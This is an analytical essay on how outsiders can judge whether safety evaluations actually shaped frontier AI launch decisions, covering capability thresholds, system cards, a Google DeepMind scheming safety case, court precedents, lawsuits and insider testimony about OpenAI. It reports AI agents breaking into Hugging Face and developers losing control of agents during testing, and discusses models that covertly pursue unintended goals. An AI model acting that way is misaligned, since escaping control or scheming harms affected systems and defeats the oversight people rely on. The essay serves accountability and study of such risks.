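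On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company was still unhappy with its progress on safety and security in January. This shows that a company can hold back a model without a strict promise to do so, so the absence of a binding threshold doesn't prove that results are irrelevant. But Amodei's condition isn't measurable, so if Anthropic releases the model in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met a standard or the company settled for the progress it had made.

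### A change eight days before a launch

A company can also keep a threshold but change what it must do when a model crosses it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, according to the company's list of versions. This version narrowed the security part of the stricter ASL-3 measures, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle them. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under those measures.

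Anthropic had probably seen many of Opus 4's test results by 14 May. If Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard, the revision let the launch go ahead as planned. Without it, the company would have had to postpone the launch, improve its security quickly or break its policy. If its security already met the old standard, the revision made no difference to this launch. Outsiders would need to know which was true before saying that the company had moved the standard to fit the launch date.

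The revision is also some evidence that the policy mattered inside the company. Leaders who were willing to ignore a rule would have little reason to amend it first. But people can take a rule seriously and still relax it when it conflicts with a launch.

Anthropic published a redline of this revision, so anyone could see what had changed. That is better than revising the standard quietly, but the timing still lets people suspect that Anthropic narrowed it for this launch. Narrowing it a year earlier, before Opus 4 existed, would not have raised that suspicion.

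### Reports that do not say what would change the conclusion

Even when a framework sets a threshold, the test report may not explain how the results relate to it. Critics made this complaint about several leading developers in 2025. The developers published many scores and concluded that their models were below a threshold, but often did not say which scores would have put the models above it.

METR notes that early that year, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI then tested o3 on four sets of questions about biology and laboratory problems. It did well on one set and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, and did not explain what result would have put it above.

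Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons, but did not compare them with human performance. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated computer networks. The earlier model had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 could hardly do better without succeeding on all three. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4.

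These conclusions may have been correct. A model can answer written questions better than an expert and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. But if a model can match experts' scores on a test without causing concern, the developer should say what score would cause concern. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether any score on that test could have affected the launch.

A developer can also change how it interprets a test. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one set of biology questions had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said the models scored below the threshold on the same questions, but it did not repeat the warning.

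Developers have some reason not to rely on a single cut-off, because a test may contain errors or its answers may have leaked into the training data. A company that followed the score mechanically could then make a bad decision. This is a good reason to let reviewers overrule a score if they explain why, but a weaker reason to withhold the cut-off, since a developer can usually publish it without revealing the test questions.

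### Scores just below a threshold

If developers published their thresholds, outsiders could look for signs that someone had adjusted the results. Suppose a developer must add expensive safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test. Without adjustment, scores between 45% and 50% should be about as common as scores between 50% and 55%. If many more fall just below the threshold than just above it, someone may be keeping scores down, for example by allowing fewer attempts or ending the test early. Drug approvals similarly cluster before regulators' deadlines.

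Scores clustered just below the threshold could mean that someone manipulated the test, but the developer might instead have made the model less capable by removing dangerous material from its training data. In that case, the threshold influenced the model itself. An outside team could help tell which happened by retesting the model with better tools and more attempts. A jump to 65% would suggest that the first test was too weak, while a score that stayed near 48% would suggest that the model's ability really was below the threshold.

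Scores above the threshold could also be missing because the developer held back the models that exceeded it and never published their results. Holding those models back would be strong evidence that the threshold mattered. The comparison therefore works best if the developer publishes every result, including those for unreleased models.

There are too few launches to detect adjustment reliably this way. Suppose adjustment causes 75% of the scores near a threshold to fall below it, instead of 50%. An analyst would need about 23 scores near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting this, using a one-sided statistical test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If one launch in ten produced a score that close, that would take about 230 launches with the same capability test and threshold. Developers replace their capability tests long before then, because newer models soon get nearly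 everything right.

Using several tests from each launch would produce more scores, but they would not be independent, since the same team tests the same model under the same deadline. Combining scores from several developers would mix different tests and thresholds, and many of those thresholds have no numerical cut-off. For now, an outsider who sees a score of 49% against a threshold of 50% would learn more by checking whether the developer changed the tasks, the tools or the number of attempts since its last model.

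## What do records of the decision show?

Thresholds usually leave reviewers some discretion, so how they used it also matters. The most direct evidence is the paperwork from the decision, which ranges from the minutes of the meeting where leaders decided on the launch to the system card that staff wrote to accompany it.

### Which records are worth most

The table lists kinds of records from most to least informative. This order is only a rule of thumb, since a frank system card can be more informative than vague minutes.

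| Record | What outsiders can learn from it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated memos and minutes from before the decision | What the leaders knew, what they were choosing between and why they chose as they did | Outsiders almost never see them, and people who expect a leak or a lawsuit may write with that in mind |
| Advice that the leaders overruled | That a warning reached the leaders and did not stop them | The warning may still have changed the safeguards or the timing |
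| Drafts of launch plans and reports | What changed after a result arrived | People revise drafts for many reasons |
| Published safety cases | The argument and evidence that the model is safe | It is often unclear whether anyone used them to decide |
| System cards written for launch | Test results, and the reasons the company chooses to give | Staff usually write them for the public, about a launch that is going ahead |

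Someone who writes a memo before a decision doesn't yet know which outcome the company will have to defend. Leaders can read the memo while they can still change their minds, so it may have helped cause the decision. If someone writes the memo afterwards, they can select reasons that fit the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose 90% of companies whose test results influenced a launch would write in the system card that the results informed their decision, and 80% of other companies would write the same. An analyst who initially thought influence was 30% likely would raise that to only about 33% after reading the sentence. The smoking-gun memo in the earlier example raised it to 90%.

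Overruled advice and drafts can show a disagreement that is missing from the final document. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised NASA not to launch if the boosters' seals were colder than 53°F. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves, and the company then sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew. Someone who read only the signed recommendation would have concluded that the company had considered the cold and accepted it. The engineers' charts, which a presidential commission later published, show that the company had reversed its advice that evening.

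When leaders overrule a warning about an AI launch, that is strong evidence that the warning did not decide whether the model was released. It is weaker evidence that the company generally ignores its tests, because leaders can have good reasons to reject particular advice.

### Deliberation and justification on paper

Two days after a surprising hacking result, the developer in the earlier hypothetical launch postponed the release. If the developer really deliberated, the memo recording that decision might compare three options: keeping the date but blocking hacking requests, releasing the model only to vetted companies, or waiting for a better misuse filter. It might note that one reviewer wanted a longer delay. It would cite the hacking result as the reason for a specific change, such as the new filter, and might set a condition, such as releasing the model only if an outside team fails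 to get past the filter. An outsider could later check whether the company kept to that condition.

If a company wrote a memo to justify a launch it already wanted, the memo would probably cover only that option. It would list the test results and the conclusion that the risk was acceptable, but not the results that would have changed that conclusion.

The reasons may also change over time. Suppose the company first says that the model cannot carry out serious attacks. When researchers show that it can, the company says that its safeguards will prevent them. When someone gets past the safeguards, it says that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Any of these reasons could be true, but if each one fails and the launch plan never changes, the plan probably did not depend on any of them. A company can legitimately adopt new reasons when it learns new facts, so the useful evidence is whether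 it reopened the decision when the old reason failed.

None of these features is conclusive. If a company gives its staff a form with a box for "options considered", they will fill it in even if the decision has already been made. A decision that the tests did shape can also be poorly recorded.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts contribute recommendations. Such a document could show what would have changed the company's mind, especially if staff wrote it before the launch decision, but the framework does not say when they must write it. The conditions might also cover only later developments, such as a serious incident, and not the test results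 that would have prevented the launch.

### A safety case with no clear decision

Even a detailed public document can leave its role in a decision unclear. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

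*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and they also read the company's safety framework and its published report on the model. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the meaning of its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

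This affects how to read the reviewers' criticisms, though it does not show that the company ignored the safety case. The reviewers applied the standards appropriate to a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper, and found serious gaps. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment", which the safety case was supposed to cover, meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

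The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required exceptional stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed. On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked dangerous stealth in real use.

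Google DeepMind did not explain in its safety case what behaviour would make the case invalid, and this gap matters most for judging whether the tests influenced the decision. The reviewers thought it particularly important because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the company assumed were missing. If the company had named a test result that would defeat its argument, and said which decision the argument supported, outsiders could at least have asked whether that result would have changed the decision.

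The reviewers praised the company for being unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of its weaknesses. So the document is good evidence that the company thought carefully about the risk, but it reveals little about what the company's leaders did with it. More time might not have helped the reviewers much, because the missing facts concerned events inside the company. A review this long would also be hard to fit in before a launch, since developers sometimes allow only days for testing, and the reviewers were unsure whether a faster one was possible.

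### How courts treat reasons that come later

American courts often have to decide whether a government agency's explanation is the real one. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court considered an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. A utility company's managers had bought its preferred shares while the SEC was considering a plan to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company, as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established about managers' duties.

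The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider this defence because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. A court must judge an agency's action on the grounds that the agency gave at the time.

Outsiders could apply the same rule to an AI launch. If a developer's records from May show that it justified a release by the model's low test scores, it should not be able to defend that decision in a July system card by citing safeguards that nobody mentioned in May. The rule gives developers an incentive to record their real reasons before they act.

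The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time based on its own experience, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. The outcome stayed the same after the original reason had failed, which suggests that it had never depended on that reason. A court applying the *Chenery* rule can therefore establish whether a decision was properly justified at the time, but not whether a different reason or test result would have changed it.

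*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) came closer to that question. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the citizenship question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The department had sent such a request in December 2017, so the order of events fitted his explanation.

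Internal records showed that Ross had begun looking into a citizenship question within about a week of taking office in early 2017, and nothing from that period suggested an interest in the Voting Rights Act. Commerce Department staff looked for another agency to request the question, trying the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office first. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became involved only after Ross had contacted the attorney general. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of providing the data, the Justice Department declined to meet. The Court concluded that the stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived".

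The request shows the risk of relying too heavily on dates. It was a formal document that predated the announcement and gave a specific reason for the decision, but it was misleading because the people who wanted the decision had arranged the request. A company could similarly ask a friendly expert for a reassuring assessment shortly before a launch, so it helps to know who asked for a document as well as its date.

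The records also had several features of real deliberation. The Census Bureau analysed three options and recommended using existing government records instead of a new question. Ross asked for an analysis of a fourth option, which combined the two, and chose it. A majority of the Court accepted that this was a reasonable choice on the evidence. So the official reason for a decision can be untrue even when the decision is defensible and the file contains real alternatives and dissent. Similarly, a model may be safe to release even if its developer never intended to act on the safety tests.

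The Court limited this kind of inquiry. Officials may take office with policies already in mind, and a court may not reject a stated reason just because the official also had other reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that opponents of government decisions would now have a strong incentive to build stories of bad faith out of the records. Critics of AI companies have the same incentive. With enough internal messages, someone can probably find an enthusiastic remark about the launch date from before the tests finished, but that alone would prove little.

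The judges could make the comparison only because the government had handed over more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross's public explanation and the Justice Department's request would not have been enough.

### What lawsuits have disclosed about OpenAI

AI companies do not normally have to produce records of their launch decisions, but a lawsuit can force them to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. He had subpoenaed the company less than seven weeks earlier as part of an investigation. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation as covering incidents caused by OpenAI's models.

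California's case against OpenAI has so far disclosed little about launches. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests and experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. If California proves this, that would show that OpenAI's leaders or staff disregarded warnings during development. It would then be more plausible that they also disregard warnings at launch, but the two decisions are different, and the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models that it removes during testing.

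California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to know them directly. The Florida Attorney General was more explicit in a separate complaint against OpenAI in June 2026, claiming personal knowledge of the company's public statements and only information and belief about everything else. These allegations are one side's account, not a court's findings.

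According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI's public reports omitted about two-thirds of the incidents and gave a seriously incomplete picture of its testing. The incidents do not show what the company's reviewers knew when they approved a launch.

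California also complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. If that is accurate, the state sued without the internal memos and minutes at the top of the ranking. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The case may bring out more documents, because each side can demand them from the other before a trial, though a settlement could end it before the public sees any of them.

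Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, prepared a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents, cited to news reports, in which AI agents got into outside systems or acted without authorisation. The allegations add no independent evidence to those reports, and also concern control of the models, not launch reviews.

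Elon Musk's case against OpenAI reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, one of the company's founders, argued that its move towards profit had betrayed the charity he had helped fund with $38 million. His lawyer also told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to prioritise safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A verdict either way would not have settled whether test results influenced OpenAI's launches, because the safety claim was a lawyer's argument and the central claim concerned the charity.

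The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many internal documents public, but few seem to show whether tests shaped a launch. A catalogue on Hugging Face includes 27 defence exhibits, among them text messages, tweets and a charitable fund's guidelines. None is a record of a launch review. This is weak evidence that no such record became public, because Musk's side had more reason than OpenAI to introduce one.

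One exhibit includes an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in November 2015, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI has also published the email. Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The email shows that the founders considered giving the board a veto over launches, but it cannot show whether they adopted the rule or whether the board used it.

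The clearest example of someone checking a claim about a launch review against the records is known mainly from press reports. In late 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which draws on an investigation by The New Yorker. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that the model was GPT-4, that the panel was a joint committee with Microsoft, and that it had approved only one of three changes.

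The two accounts may rely on the same people. If they are right, the written approvals corrected what the board had heard. The accounts don't show whether Altman was mistaken or dishonest, or whether OpenAI released the other two changes without approval. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports Mira Murati's sworn statement that Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board. This raises a similar problem, and the obvious way to check her statement would be to read the lawyers' written advice.

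Outsiders also lack an official account of the period. An independent investigation examined the allegations that led the board to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, but according to Tech Brew it produced no written report.

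## How far can insider accounts be trusted?

Because the investigation into Altman's dismissal produced no written report, most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal reviews in that period comes from people who worked there or served as directors. Each of them saw only part of what happened and had reasons to describe it in a particular way. Five questions help to decide how much an account is worth:

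- Was the person present? Someone who sat in the meeting knows more than someone who heard about it afterwards.
- What does the person gain? Money, a grudge or a competing business can shape a story, and so can loyalty.
- When did they first say it? Later events can't have coloured an account from the week of the launch.
- Can anyone check it? A named model, date or colleague gives other people something to look for.
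- Who stayed silent? People who could confirm or deny the account may have legal or financial reasons to say nothing.

Outsiders can most closely examine the accounts about the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint committee with Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through this process.

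### The early test of GPT-4 in India

Several insiders say Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had reviewed it. If they are right, the review cannot have influenced that trial, although it could still have influenced GPT-4's wider release in 2023.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said in the New York Times that some colleagues thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 2024). He was reporting what colleagues believed, so his account does poorly on the first question. Microsoft denied the claim but reportedly reversed its denial later. If so, the reversal is much better evidence than the original claim, because Microsoft knew which model it had used and had to contradict its own earlier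 statement.

Outsiders can check part of the story. Fortune (2023) found signs that users in India had used the chatbot months before it became notorious, including a complaint dated 23 November 2022. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, so the chatbot could have been using it, but users can't tell which model is answering. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This statement could be true even if Microsoft later switched some users to GPT-4.

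Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the India test came before the safety board's review. She had reasons to be critical, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, as Piedmont Exedra reported, and OpenAI had closed its long-term safety teams. But she also told the jury that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This did not help Musk's side, so she was probably not shaping her evidence to suit him. However, her comment about xAI doesn't show that she saw the India test herself.

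Together, these accounts make it likely that the test went ahead without a review. They don't show what a review would have found, or whether Microsoft would have cancelled the test if the review had found problems. They also don't show that OpenAI's leaders chose to skip the review, since Microsoft ran the test. In *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the accusation against Altman is that he did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

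### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Murati said under oath that Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Her account is stronger on the first question because she took part in the conversation. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the board anyway.

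Ilya Sutskever has also testified about the episode, but his account came from Murati, so it adds almost nothing to hers. In 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he gave the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but he "knew it through secondhand knowledge".

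The memo is still useful for dating Murati's complaint. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*…, notes that Musk has a competing company too. But she can't have invented the complaint to help her company or Musk's suit, because the memo reached the directors before Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when she had not yet founded the company and Musk had not yet filed the suit.

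She might have had other motives in 2023, since she was unhappy with how Altman managed her. Yet she criticised the directors for dismissing him. The Verge (2026) describes 78 text messages over 14 hours in which she and Altman discussed his possible return. Someone determined to force him out would probably have acted differently, although she may simply have feared that the company would collapse.

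She has fairly strong evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different answers. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have been less clear with one of them. Kwon, or any messages between the two men, could help settle this.

If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo did get its review before launch, but the episode suggests that the review depended on a single executive deciding to check what she had been told. Neither witness says what the safety board would have done after a bad result.

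Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year beforehand, which may have made him too ready to believe Murati. By the time of his deposition he had left OpenAI to start another AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. His admission that he had not checked the story was embarrassing, which would normally make it more believable, but it also helped OpenAI.

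### What the directors could see

As a director, Helen Toner knew what Altman told the board about safety reviews, but not necessarily what happened in them. According to Silicon UK, she said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". She said this made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working.

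Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had a reason to defend that decision. At the time of the dismissal, the directors said only that he was not consistently candid, and she gave these details six months later. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the outside investigation had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. Both statements could be true, since directors can dismiss someone for misleading them about safety reviews without believing that any product is unsafe.

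In her deposition for the Musk trial, Toner said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. This is faint praise, but it is notable because Toner is a critic. Lopatto also noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses whether Microsoft had been there, which was a good question even though the lawyers had an obvious interest in the answer.

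### Executives are witnesses too

Executives usually know best why a company launched or delayed a model, but they also tend to have the most to gain from a particular answer. At the trial, Altman was defending both his company and his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him and award tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor.

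The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether Altman or Murati was right about the safety board.

Saying that a model was delayed for safety reasons makes a company look much better than saying that the model was unfinished or that there weren't enough chips. The claim may well be true, but a company would often make it even if it were false.

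Suppose a company has delayed a launch, and an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety test was the reason. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| What the company says | Chance if safety was the reason | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Analyst's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We delayed it for safety" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Nothing about the reason | 8% | 20% | 0.4 | 15% |
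| "We were short of chips" | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 4% |

The flattering claim about safety raises the estimate by only nine percentage points. The admission about chips is much stronger evidence, because a company would seldom give that explanation if it had a better one. Silence also changes the estimate more than the safety claim does, because this company would nearly always take credit for safety if it could.

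An admission can also support the claim that tests matter. Suppose a company tells its investors that it lost a large contract because of a failed safety test. That statement deserves more weight than the same claim in a launch announcement, because it may lower the company's share price and lying to investors can be illegal. However, an executive might still use safety as an excuse for disappointing sales.

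The same reasoning applies to critics. A former employee's claim that a launch was reckless is weak evidence if they would have said so whatever happened. It is stronger evidence if they also praise other launches or describe a detail that weakens their own case. One of the better accounts of the GPT-4o tests came from a member of the preparedness team who thought the schedule was too tight but the testing was sufficient.

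### Who speaks and who stays silent

The people who speak publicly are not a random sample of those who know what happened. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. Platformer described the public accusations as thin, but said these agreements might explain why.

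Vox had reported a month earlier that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned in the company. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harsher terms. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and expected to lose equity worth more than the rest of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about Bing.

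Equity can keep current staff quiet without any agreement. Someone whose savings depend on the company's value has a reason not to damage it, and may also find it easier to believe that the launch was safe. After Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they trusted its safety reviews. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

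Unhappy staff have more reason to call a journalist than satisfied ones. Suppose 100 people know how a company decided on a launch, and 20 of them think it ignored the tests. If five of those 20 speak to reporters, but only two of the other 80 do, the public hears mostly critics. If non-disparagement agreements then silence four of the critics, the public hears one critic and two defenders. Opinions inside the company are the same in both cases, so counting critics and defenders is a poor way to judge the launch.

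Outside testers can provide some balance. Most of the OpenAI testers who spoke to Sherwood News thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process. But OpenAI had chosen them, and testers seldom see what leaders do with their findings. Testers also disagree. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, took his concerns to one of OpenAI's directors after finding that a supposedly safer version behaved almost the same.

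Hindsight distorts accounts even when the witness is honest. A person who learns in November that the directors have dismissed the chief executive may remember a confusing conversation from September as a lie. If a model later causes harm, people may recall being more worried at launch than they were, while a tester who warned of harm that never happened may forget how serious the risk seemed. Messages written at the time are the best protection against this, so Murati's screenshots may be better evidence than her testimony three years later.

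### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting problems, or use contracts to stop them. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

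The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If a company publicly claims that it completed a required review, a safety team member who knows it didn't could report the false claim. The employee would have a weaker case if the company completed every step but its leaders had already decided to launch, because that may not break any law.

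California's Senate Bill 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also does not cover a marketing manager who knows that leaders set the launch date before the tests, although the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who report inside the company or to the authorities, and in some circumstances those who go public, for example if the authorities do not act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Confidentiality agreements cannot remove these rights. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, and it is unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

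California's ban on misleading statements could also make executives' claims more informative. If it cut the table's 60% chance of a false safety claim to 20%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the analyst's estimate would rise to 66% instead of 39%. A cut that large is probably optimistic, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

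## What would have been released without the test?

To judge whether a test result influenced a launch, outsiders have to work out what the company would have done with a different result, and even an honest insider can describe only what it did. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to check a causal claim. They can compare real cases with and without the suspected cause, such as developers with and without safety frameworks, or they can take a single case and imagine it without the cause.

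Anyone who says that a test delayed a launch is making a claim about what would have happened without the test. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that counterfactual arguments differ from factual ones only in degree, since both depend on good assumptions, sound logic and a fit with the evidence. Many historians distrust counterfactuals. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recounts that E. H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game and complained, among other things, that people imagine whatever suits their argument. An AI company, for example, would like to believe that it would have launched much sooner if it had cared less about safety, while its critics would like to believe that nothing would have changed.

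### Changing only the result

In the hypothetical launch from earlier, a developer planned to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May it learned that the model was unexpectedly good at hacking, and on 12 May it postponed the release to 22 June. The simplest counterfactual is the same launch with a reassuring result on 10 May.

Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in a book first published in 1996, proposed criteria for judging whether a counterfactual is plausible. According to Levy, analysts should state clearly what they are changing and what they think would follow, change as little history as possible, and keep the imagined story consistent with itself and with what researchers already know about how such events unfold. The reasoning should also yield predictions that can be checked in other cases.

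Analysts have to specify how the change comes about. Levy's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Austria-Hungary might have responded differently if the shot had missed him but killed his wife than if no one had tried to kill him. Similarly, the hacking test could have given a reassuring result because the model was worse at hacking, or because the testers missed what it could do. A model that is worse at hacking is probably also worse at ordinary programming, so an analyst who imagines one may be changing how much customers want it as well as the test result. The company might then postpone the launch to improve the model.

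This breaks a requirement that Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability. The imagined change must be compatible with everything the analyst assumes would have stayed the same. It is therefore better to imagine the same model and a test that happened to miss its ability. This works best if a miss was a real possibility. If the testers thought on 9 May that the model was as likely to pass as to fail, the analyst has to change very little about what happened.

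The claimed effect should be specific, but each added detail makes the claim less likely to be true. Someone might say that after a good result the company would have released the model on 1 June, to all customers, with its existing filter and at the planned price. If each of those four details is 90% likely and they are independent, the whole claim is only 66% likely. Predictions about the more distant future are also less reliable. It is much easier to judge whether the model would have come out on 1 June than which company would have led the market a year later.

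A small, plausible change may not alter the outcome. A few ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president in 2000, but Levy cites a detailed study by Frank Harvey, who concluded that Gore probably would have invaded Iraq too, contrary to what many people assume. Similarly, an analyst who imagines a reassuring result on 10 May still has to show that the model would have come out on 1 June.

### Evidence for the default path

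Fearon criticised Alfred Stepan's well-known account of Brazil's 1964 military coup for leaving out this step. Stepan argued that the coup might not have happened if President João Goulart had chosen different strategies, but he did not explain in enough detail what would have happened if Goulart had kept his divided coalition together. If no civilian could have governed Brazil for long, Goulart's choices mattered less than they seemed to.

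For a launch, the missing step is the default path, meaning what the company was on course to do before the result arrived. Several kinds of evidence can help to reconstruct it:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target dates | When the company meant to launch | Managers may set an early date to motivate staff, without expecting to meet it |
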